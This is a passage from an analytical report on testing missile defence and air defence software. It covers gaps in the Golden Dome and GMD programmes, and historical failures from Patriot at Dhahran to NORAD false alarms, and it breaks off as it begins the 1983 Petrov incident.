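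The MDA has sped up the independent accreditation of its models, but DOT&E still found significant gaps. Nobody had validated the models of the debris left by an intercept, and there was no accredited model of Patriot. The Patriot gap matters mainly for regional defence. The debris gap also affects homeland defence, because commanders plan to fire several interceptors at each missile, and the later ones may have to search through debris from the first. In the two-interceptor test of 2019, the second kill vehicle searched the debris, found no other warhead and hit the most dangerous object it could identify, but this was a single observation of a single target.

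The MDA also cannot yet simulate the whole system, from first detection to final intercept, in enough detail. It was developing such a simulation but removed the funding in fiscal year 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. Sherman (2025), in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding*, reported an earlier DOT&E warning about this gap. DOT&E now says that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. The simulation would help most in assessing large raids and the links between systems, which live tests rarely cover.

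Cyber-attack is another gap. DOT&E says nobody has rigorously tested the whole system against it in realistic conditions, partly because other tests ran late or equipment was unavailable.

A major reason DOT&E rejected the MDA's test plan in December 2024 was a lack of funding for the ships that collect data during flights over the ocean. The MDA has since received the money to replace one ship and part of the money for a second, and it expects them to be fully operational in fiscal years 2030 and 2031. It is also rewriting its approach to testing. In written testimony to the House of Representatives, the agency's director promised test opportunities at least every quarter, combining flight, ground and cyber testing (Collins, 2026).

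That would be a large improvement on GMD's history. But eight tests in two years without a failure would show only that the failure probability is below 31%, at 95% confidence. The main benefit of testing more often is that engineers would find surprises sooner.

### Golden Dome

The new pace of testing is meant to serve Golden Dome, the much larger shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The plan is to combine existing defences with new ones, including interceptors in orbit, and to stop cruise missiles, hypersonic weapons and drones as well as ballistic missiles. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told senators that it would have an operational capability by the summer of 2028 and cost about $183 billion, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026). The Congressional Budget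 Office (CBO) put the cost at $1.2 trillion. Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026) reports Guetlein's reply that the CBO's estimate did not reflect current plans, but the programme has not published them.

Orbiting interceptors leave very little time for a human decision. They are meant to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, which lasts three to five minutes. The American Physical Society calculates that they would have to fire less than a minute after sensors confirm the launch. Because the interceptors circle the Earth, most are out of reach at any given moment. Scoles (2026), in *How Golden Dome’s space-based missile interceptors would work*, cites a CBO estimate that about 7,800 interceptor satellites would be needed to face ten missiles launched at nearly the same time. The society estimates 4,000 to 16,000 for ten North Korean missiles,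 depending on how long the engines burn. Software would have to assign the few satellites within range to the missiles they should attack.

Firing by mistake would also be dangerous. Interceptors aimed at a North Korean missile could pass over China, and any that missed could drop debris there or in Russia. The software therefore has to distinguish a threatening launch from a harmless one with very high confidence, using less evidence than GMD has time to collect.

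Guetlein has said that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards "more and more automation" as the threat accelerates (quoted in Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). He also told senators that artificial intelligence would help interpret more sensor data and aim weapons better. Collins says that the MDA is building machine learning into the whole network of sensors and weapons, partly to allocate interceptors in large raids.

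A system with adjustable automation needs separate evidence for each setting. Thousands of drills in which people approve every shot would provide little evidence about the automatic mode. That mode would get the least practice in peacetime because it would take over only in the largest attacks. The rule for changing modes, whether software or procedure, can also fail. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens if an adversary learns how to trigger the change.

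Very little is public about how the United States is testing Golden Dome, its homeland missile defence programme. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first two large tests were meant to validate command software and new links between sensors and weapons. One took place in June 2026 at White Sands in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's deputy head, said that the tests put unprecedented stress on the ranges and that the aim was to "learn where failure is". Officials called the tests promising but did not publish the number of runs, the failure criteria or the results. Larger tests were to follow over the next year if Congress funded them.

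Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, searched its contract awards for a rule connecting sensor to weapon, a model for rehearsing it and a test to prove that it works. They found none of these. Some of this work may be classified or part of a broader contract, so the search does not prove that nobody is doing it, but outsiders have no evidence on which to judge the decision software.

### The critics and the supporters

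The critics' technical case is mostly about *q*. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack, which could include hundreds or thousands of missiles, dozens of decoys and weapons designed to evade the shield. They argue that even the smaller attacks some supporters have in mind would be hard to stop. One Russian submarine acting without authority could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, and GMD has never been tested against more than one warhead at a time. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) use their own model and reach a similar view of the orbiting interceptors. They conclude that highly effective countermeasures are "within easy reach" of Russia and China.

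These sources overlap, since Lamb and Grego also led the American Physical Society's study and Grego has worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists. The sources' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate inquiries would be. But much of their account of GMD rests on official documents, and DOT&E independently reports that tests have lacked variety in decoys and raid sizes.

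Oversight is also a concern. In Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?*, the physicist David Wright points to the cuts at DOT&E and to the programme's exemption from the usual practice of testing weapons before buying them. Some of the office's remaining staff told GAO that they had been assigned programmes outside their expertise.

Supporters answer that the present defence is thin and getting weaker as threats improve. Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, told the same Senate hearing that Golden Dome would add to nuclear deterrence. Several layers would give more chances to hit each missile and make an attack harder to plan. Guetlein said the basic technology already exists, the greatest challenge is organisational, and the programme can switch technologies if one part falls behind.

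The deterrence argument is reasonable and, as in the 1985 dispute, does not require a very reliable shield. But Guetlein also told senators that Golden Dome is designed to protect "the entire homeland", and that claim requires far stronger evidence.

Layers of defence help only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose three layers each stop 80% of the missiles that reach them, and their failures are independent. Only 0.8% of missiles get through. Now suppose that in 5% of attacks the command software shared by all three layers misclassifies the missiles as debris. Every missile gets through in those attacks, which raises the average to about 5.8%. Guetlein's plan to link old and new weapons through one command network may well improve each layer, but it also creates more opportunities for faults that affect every layer at once.

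The Next Generation Interceptor, a better interceptor that carries several kill vehicles, will not settle the matter soon. Motor problems delayed it by 18 months, according to Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*. Collins expects a trial flight of two kill vehicles in 2028, the first two flights of the complete interceptor in 2029 and delivery in 2030. Golden Dome's first version is due before either of the 2029 flights. Even if both of those flights succeed, they will rule out only a failure probability above 78%, at 95% confidence.

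Gopalaswamy and Dant propose Israel's civil defence authority as a model for automation. It can send warnings within seconds of a radar detection, without anyone approving them. Israeli officials wrote the rules in advance, which the United States could also do. But they then tested the rules against thousands of real launches, which the United States cannot do because its homeland has never come under missile attack.

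## What failed when air defence software met combat

Unlike the homeland system, America's regional air defences have faced real attacks, and investigators have published accounts of several failures. Patriot let a missile through in 1991 and shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Ships using the Navy's Aegis system shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and an American fighter in 2024. Each time, someone had made a wrong assumption about how the system would be used.

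### Dhahran, 1991: the Patriot clock

Engineers designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected each battery to move often to avoid detection and to operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War, the Army used Patriot against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound, and generally kept the batteries in fixed positions. *Patriot Missile Defense* (General Accounting Office, 1992) explains how this use exposed an error in the software's arithmetic.

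When the radar detected something like a Scud, the software predicted where it would be on the radar's next scan. It then processed only the echoes from a small area around that point, called the range gate. The software treated an object inside the gate as a confirmed Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the software found nothing there and did not track the missile.

The prediction depended on the missile's speed and on the time. The computer counted time since its last restart in whole tenths of a second, and then had to convert the count to seconds. In binary, a tenth is a recurring fraction, as a third is in decimal:

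0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100…

The computer's registers were 24 bits long, so it had to cut the fraction off somewhere. GAO does not print the stored value, but a cut after 23 binary places reproduces the clock errors in its table:

1. With 23 binary places, a computer can store only multiples of 1/8,388,608.
2. A tenth equals 838,860.8 of these units. The computer kept 838,860 and lost 0.8 of a unit.
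3. That loss is 0.8 ÷ 8,388,608, or about 0.00000009537 seconds for every tenth of a second counted.
4. In 100 hours the clock counts 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million tenths.
5. The total error is 3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 = 0.3433 seconds.
6. GAO's table converts this into a shift of 687 metres, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second.

GAO's text gives a lower Scud speed of 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 metres per second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. The gate was far out of place at either speed. Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. The percentages for 8 and 20 hours below come from GAO, and the others are scaled in proportion.

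| Hours since restart | Clock error | Shift of the gate | Shift as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 seconds | 330 metres | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres | 250% |

Rounding to the nearest unit would have cut the error to a quarter of its size. Patriot could then have run for about 80 hours before losing track of Scuds, which still would not have been long enough at Dhahran.

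The software had a second weakness, which Ladkin (2015) discusses in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*. Another engineer, Martyn Thomas, had asked why the calculation used the time since start-up at all. To predict a missile's next position, the software needed only the short time since the radar last detected it. If it had measured that interval directly, its imprecise value for a tenth would have done almost no harm.

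The Army had two weeks' warning. Israeli commanders used data recorders on their Patriots, and on 11 February 1991 the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received their finding that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. American commanders had decided not to use recorders because they feared the devices would cause an unexpected shutdown. Army officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours at a time, so they thought the Israeli case was unusual, but they still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that a correction was coming, but they did not specify a number of hours.

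They could easily have worked it out, because the shift grows in proportion to running time. A shift of 20% after eight hours means 50% after 20 hours. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have taken at most four and a half minutes a day and kept the gate close enough to track a Scud.

By 25 February, the battery protecting Dhahran's air base had been running for more than 100 hours. It did not engage the Scud that killed the 28 soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, adds that the upgrade had low priority because specialists did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long.

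The software error was the direct cause, and a 1970s computer with short registers made it easier to make. But the error would have done little harm in the use the designers had in mind, because the gate would have been only about 27 metres out after four hours. The fault was known but remained in place because of the officials' assumption about running times and the vague message that followed from it. GAO's account does not suggest that the crew disobeyed an instruction.

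One simulated Scud attack at the end of a two-day run would probably have revealed the fault, whereas thousands of simulated attacks would not have if each run began soon after a restart. The Army ran an endurance test after the war. Ladkin notes that GAO does not say whether Patriot's requirements set a maximum running time. If they did not, nobody had told the testers how long their runs needed to be.

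### Iraq, 2003: friendly aircraft classified as missiles

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot did much better against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But it also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery.

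Patriot's job in Iraq in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no general role against aircraft. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to follow everything else in the sky.

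The first loss was a British Tornado, early on 23 March local time. This account follows the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an IFF signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules allowed.

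Several protections had failed together:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known Iraqi threat.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery could check encrypted IFF replies, known as Mode 4, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted kind that all coalition aircraft used.
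- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

The last two failures may have had the same cause, since the inquiry thought the poor communications might have made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes. If so, multiplying separate failure probabilities for these protections would have underestimated the risk.

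Two days later, according to Ding, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board says the crew believed they were attacking an enemy missile site.

In early April Patriot shot down a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Washington Post (2004) reported that, according to the military investigation, operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Ding suggests the cause was "ghost tracks". When several nearby Patriot radars follow the same aircraft, their pulses can combine into the track of a ballistic missile that does not exist. This explanation draws partly on what the person who first proposed it called an informed guess. If it is right, the agreement among the three groups added little evidence that the jet was a missile, because the same false track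 could have misled all of them.

The board could not establish the exact causes of the incidents but identified three broader weaknesses. First, Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Second, the links between Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft were too weak to combine their data into one reliable picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, and crews learned to trust its software. That suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missile engagements among about 41,000 coalition flights.

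Wrongful engagements this rare are hard to rule out by testing. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. To show with 95% confidence that the risk per flight is below that, testers would need about 61,000 representative friendly flights without a wrongful shot. Yet the two aircraft made up 18% of the 11 publicly recorded targets at which Patriot fired in the war. Ding gives 25%, but that counts the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire. The error rate can therefore be very low per flight but high among the targets a crew shoots at.

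The board wanted more operator control, but people had approved both shots after the software gave them wrong information. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have done much better with so little time and information. The British inquiry gives some support to the board's view, since it found that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, the same delay could be fatal if the target were a missile.

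The board recommended fixing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and changing Patriot's software, displays and training. The British inquiry led to recommendations for a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check after take-off. Work on both was under way when the ministry published its summary.

Acting on earlier test results might have helped more than further testing. Ding quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational tests had revealed the risk of Patriot misidentifying aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody had corrected the problem or covered it in training. Exposing the ghost-track problem would probably have required a new test, with several batteries close together and many friendly aircraft overhead, some with their IFF switched off.

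### USS *Vincennes*, 1988: correct data, wrong report

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats had attacked merchant ships. Its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter, fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board. According to Ding, the decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

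The official investigation found that the Aegis system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, while the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. The Navy had assumed that a crew with accurate data would not misread it in combat.

Ding collects several explanations for the crew's mistake:

- The display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads, on paper or with a calculator.
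- Someone may have mistaken the aircraft's range, which was decreasing, for its altitude.
- The computer may have changed the aircraft's track number, the label that identifies it in the system. *Vincennes* had called it 4474. A nearby ship, USS *Sides*, had entered it as 4131, and Aegis may have adopted that number. When the crew asked for an update on 4474, the number had passed to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman.
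- The crew expected an attack and may have fitted the evidence to that expectation. Investigators called this "scenario fulfillment".

The track-number explanation comes from a reconstruction by Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer, and remains uncertain. It accounts for several people reporting a descent and is compatible with the official finding, because Aegis would have given them the correct altitude of the wrong aircraft. Later research has challenged the fourth explanation and put more weight on poor displays and too much information. These causes could have worked together, since a crew that expects an attack has less reason to question a reading that confirms it.

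In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, foresaw the display problem and argued for an indicator showing how fast altitude was changing. RCA's managers reasonably objected that screen space was limited, that operators might have too much to read, and that the width of the radar beam could make the figure unreliable. Jaffe's supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for it.

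The blame is hard to divide between software and people. The crew misreported the aircraft, and the captain's pursuit of the boats added to the time pressure, but the system made the aircraft easier to misread. Besides adding the missing indicator, an obvious fix suggested by Dotterway's reconstruction is an alert when a track number changes. Ding does not say whether the Navy made either change.

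The tests before 1988 were poorly suited to finding this fault. GAO published an audit three weeks after the shootdown, but its interviews had finished in March, so hindsight cannot have influenced what people told the auditors. According to Ding, testing at RCA's site in New Jersey took place on land, without real missile firings and with a different version from the one on ships. In sea trials, threats came from a predictable area, and the crew could tell that a test was about to begin when aircraft left that area. A better test would have put a climbing airliner on the screen during a simulated battle with boats, with another ship sharing its tracks, and checked what the operators reported.

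### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024: friendly jets shown as unknown

The Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* notes that the ship was the first of its class to complete a modernisation that included major upgrades to its air defences. It was in charge of air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s group, which was fighting the Houthis in Yemen.

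The crew could normally recognise friendly aircraft electronically through IFF and through Link 16, a radio network over which ships and aircraft share their positions. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation on frequent problems with both. IFF information on the screen was sometimes out of date. Replies in Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, sometimes failed to appear, and IFF data did not always match the tracks that the ships shared. Link 16 had repeatedly dropped out in the preceding days.

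Air Force Times gives a timeline from the 152-page investigation. The carrier launched strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. on 21 December. Link 16 failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders switched some strike aircraft to defending the ships. Later, people on *Gettysburg* believed every friendly aircraft had landed, but some were still returning.

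The crew managing air defence in the ship's combat information centre had also changed shifts. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning. The jets appeared as "unknown" contacts, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the finding that the team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

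At 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, already 22 December in the Red Sea, *Gettysburg* fired one missile at each of two jets. The first crew ejected before the missile hit their aircraft. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but almost five minutes passed after the first report without a cease-fire order.

The crew had also had to reduce radar coverage until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, and a radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar. Even so, the investigation concluded that operators across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other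 mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology and called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only human and organisational causes: too little joint training, too little willingness on the cruiser *Gettysburg* to challenge decisions, and poor cohesion in the group. But at a press briefing the same day, a Navy official said that the software problem with IFF (identification friend or foe) "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". Other ships could therefore also shoot down a friendly aircraft, and replacing the crew of *Gettysburg* would not remove that risk.

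Another official said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. That sum covers more than the IFF fault, and officials said the corrections were still under way in December 2025. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. The public accounts include no test results for the corrected software, so outsiders cannot tell how well it works.

The most useful test would have been a long exercise with the whole group, in which jets returned during a simulated missile attack while IFF and Link 16 failed intermittently. *Gettysburg* had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. An official said that if one joint exercise had been longer, the group could have tried another method when something did not work. A long exercise could also have tested whether a new shift knew which equipment had failed, which no test of the software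 alone would show.

### What recurs across the four cases

| | Dhahran | Iraq | *Vincennes* | *Gettysburg* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 100 hours without a restart | No known role | No known role | Weeks of recurring equipment faults |
| Changed mission | Fixed defence against ballistic missiles instead of mobile defence against aircraft | Missile defence among thousands of friendly flights | Air defence during a battle with small boats | Strike aircraft switched to defence that night |
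| Links between systems | Corrected software arrived late | A battery lacked its own communications equipment | Two ships' track numbers may have become confused | The data link failed for three hours |
| Mistaken belief | Users do not run Patriot for long periods | The approaching object is a missile | The aircraft is descending | IFF works and all friendly jets have landed |

Long running time is clearly a cause only at Dhahran. The other three patterns appear in every case, although late software delivery and a failed radio network are different kinds of broken link. Mistaken beliefs are probably the hardest to test for, because a tester who shares the belief has no reason to question it. The officials who assumed Patriot would run for short periods were also responsible for its software.

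Much of the software did what its designers intended. Aegis showed the *Vincennes* crew the correct altitude, and Patriot's broad criteria in 2003 identified objects that flew like anti-radiation missiles. Even Patriot's 1991 clock might have passed a test that lasted a few hours. Verification could have found the IFF fault on *Gettysburg* if the specification covered exchanges with other systems, but finding most of the other problems required validation with real crews in realistic conditions.

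Ding argues that such accidents stem from how the military buys software. Developers write down the requirements, build the system and let its users try it near the end, when changes are expensive. Jaffe recalled that the Navy's review of the Aegis requirements included only one meeting, which lasted a few hours. Ding adds that military officers usually staff accident inquiries and tend to avoid examining decisions by senior procurement officials. Ding's account explains *Vincennes* and the neglected Patriot problems fairly well, but it explains less about *Gettysburg*, where the crew's failure to report known faults would have been dangerous with any software.

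The British inquiry found that a working IFF would have saved the Tornado, and that a delay by the Patriot crew probably would have too. Because either change could have prevented the loss by itself, nobody can divide the blame into percentages that add up to 100. It is more useful to ask which changes would have prevented the accident and which of those would also prevent others. A better decision by one captain protects aircraft once, but a corrected IFF program protects them near every ship that receives it.

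In all four cases, someone had noticed at least part of the problem beforehand. But investigators start from an accident and look back for warnings, so these cases can't show how well a known, uncorrected fault predicts failure in combat. Large systems have many known faults (the F-35 simulator had 65 deficiencies), and most may never matter. To measure how well warnings predict failure, someone would also have to count the warnings that no accident followed.

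### Missing successes and undisclosed failures

We can learn little from these cases about how often air defence software fails, because the failures that lead to published inquiries are not a random sample, and successes attract less investigation. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that in 2003, besides the nine missiles that Patriot engaged, there were six others that crews chose not to fire at because of where they were going to land. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the carrier group shot down two real anti-ship missiles and two attack drones around the time of the *Gettysburg* incident. More than 30 Navy ships had taken part in the wider fighting, and the published accounts do not count the friendly aircraft that they correctly left alone, which were also successes.

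Some failures are also missing from the record, since a missile that misses a friendly aircraft leaves no wreck to explain. The military's first statement about *Gettysburg* mentioned only the jet the cruiser had hit. The Navy's December 2025 release described the shot at a second jet, and the investigation revealed that the cruiser had tracked a third without firing at it. At Dhahran, the Americans chose not to use recorders, so earlier tracking errors could have gone unnoticed if they did no visible damage. Parts of the record remain secret, including the full Defense Science Board report and much of the *Gettysburg* investigation.

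All four cases involve American systems, partly because the United States has published more about its failures than many other countries have. Ding chose only American cases because the archives and interviewees were accessible. The lack of similar reports from other countries is not evidence that their air defence software is more reliable.

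## False alarms in missile warning and public alert systems

A warning system can report an attack when nothing is coming, unlike the friendly-fire cases, in which crews misidentified real aircraft. The people who receive the report may have only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

The chance that a missile alarm is real depends partly on how rare attacks are. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a detector never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. A million days would contain, on average, one attack and about 100 false alarms, so about 1% of alarms would be real.

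Most of this detector's alarms are false because attacks are a hundred times rarer than its mistakes. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to one in 1,000 a day, a million such days would contain 1,000 attacks and still about 100 false alarms, so about 91% of alarms would be real. Nobody knows the real daily chance of an attack, so nobody can calculate the true percentage, and anyone who responds to an alarm is relying on a guess about that chance.

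Real systems produce doubtful signals far more often. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe how American officers dealt with them at three levels of telephone conference. The two senators investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee and counted the conferences from January 1979 to June 1980:

- Duty officers held 147 "missile display conferences" about possible threats to North America, roughly one every four days, and another 3,703 for routine reasons.
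- Four of these events led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior officers.
- None led to a "missile attack conference", which brings in the President. By October 1980 nobody had ever called one.

### The moon, 1960

The radar station at Thule in Greenland was the first of three that the United States built to watch for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. It reached its first operational status on 1 October 1960, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history. Its radars sent out two fans of energy, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. Computers could estimate an object's path and where it would land from the way it passed through the fans.

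On 5 October the moon rose through the lower fan of the Thule radar and, 20 minutes later, through the upper one. The alarm at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning centre in Colorado, went to level five, the highest at the time. Ray does not explain why a radar with a range of 2,500 nautical miles reported the moon, but the computer probably matched the moon's echoes to the wrong pulses. A radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. An echo from the edge of Thule's range takes about 0.03 seconds, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses, and if the computer matches the old echo to a recent pulse, it places the moon much too close.

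NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computers predicted no impacts. The object was also much slower than a missile, which would have completed roughly half its flight in those 20 minutes. Ray mentions no response by bombers or other forces. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, reports that the signals indicated an attack with 99.9% certainty. If that figure is right, it cannot have been the probability of an attack, because that also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. It may have been the certainty that the echoes came from a real object, which they did.

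Engineers at Thule stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computers. Then vehicles near the antennas and some maintenance equipment set off alarms. After engineers fixed those problems, satellites set off more alarms until the system was modified in July 1961. Each repair removed a cause that had already produced an alarm. The original requirement called for a system that would reject meteors and atmospheric effects, but Ray's summary of it does not mention the moon. Budget cuts had also postponed a tracking radar meant to reduce false alarms, so Thule began operating without one.

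### An exercise that looked like an attack, 1979

By 1979 the United States also had satellites that detected the heat from missile engines. NORAD's main computer system combined data from the sensors and sent the results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The system had 84 computers and more than 10 million instructions, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

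On 9 November 1979, data from a test scenario entered the live system, and displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo, forwards Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed something was wrong, because some sensors sent data to them directly as well as through NORAD. The displays showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches.

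Brown wrote that officers judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight to declare that there was no attack. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off, without the President aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown's report is more likely to be right because he wrote it much closer to the event, although he had an interest in sounding reassuring.

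Nobody established exactly how the test data entered the live system. Press reports said that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records from an independent research institute, calls this a distortion. Software was simulating an attack to test the computers, and its output somehow reached the regular display. NORAD's commander later said that the precise failure could not be reproduced, and in March 1980 he still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

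NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but officials refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the government spent $16 million on a test centre away from the live system.

### A chip and a message full of zeros, 1980

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. In late spring 1980, a 46-cent chip in the device that assembled the messages began to fail and randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

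The first false display, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. The second, on 3 June, went on much longer. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's reports to Carter, gives these times:

| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC's display shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
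| 6 minutes | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers soon recognised the data as false: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. In Brown (1980), *False Missile Alerts*, the Defense Secretary says recognition took two to three minutes. Yet the alert lasted about as long as an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

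Programmers then added a check that was supposed to catch the error. On 6 June NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and reproduced it. The new check did not stop the false data, and SAC's crews started their engines again in an alert that lasted 17 minutes. GAO counts it as a fifth threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, says that officers kept it below that level. The suspected chip did not fail again in later tests.

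The more useful repairs changed the design around the chip. NORAD changed the line-test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. Programmers added checks that the message sent matched the data behind it. NORAD's staff got a display of what they were sending to other command posts, which they had previously been unable to see. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

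GAO concluded in 1981 that these changes should prevent similar alarms. In 1985 GAO reported that NORAD had addressed the known causes but that false events were continuing.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told a colleague that he had received a call at 3 a.m. reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and a third cancelled the alarm a minute before he planned to call the President. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the calls in November 1979, while Kimball places them on 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the number 2,200 contains only 2s and 0s. If the story is accurate, the false warning kept moving up the chain of command after lower-ranking officers had begun to doubt it.

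### Petrov's judgement, 1983

In September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre that received data from Soviet warning satellites when the system showed several launches of American Minuteman missiles (UPI, 2019).

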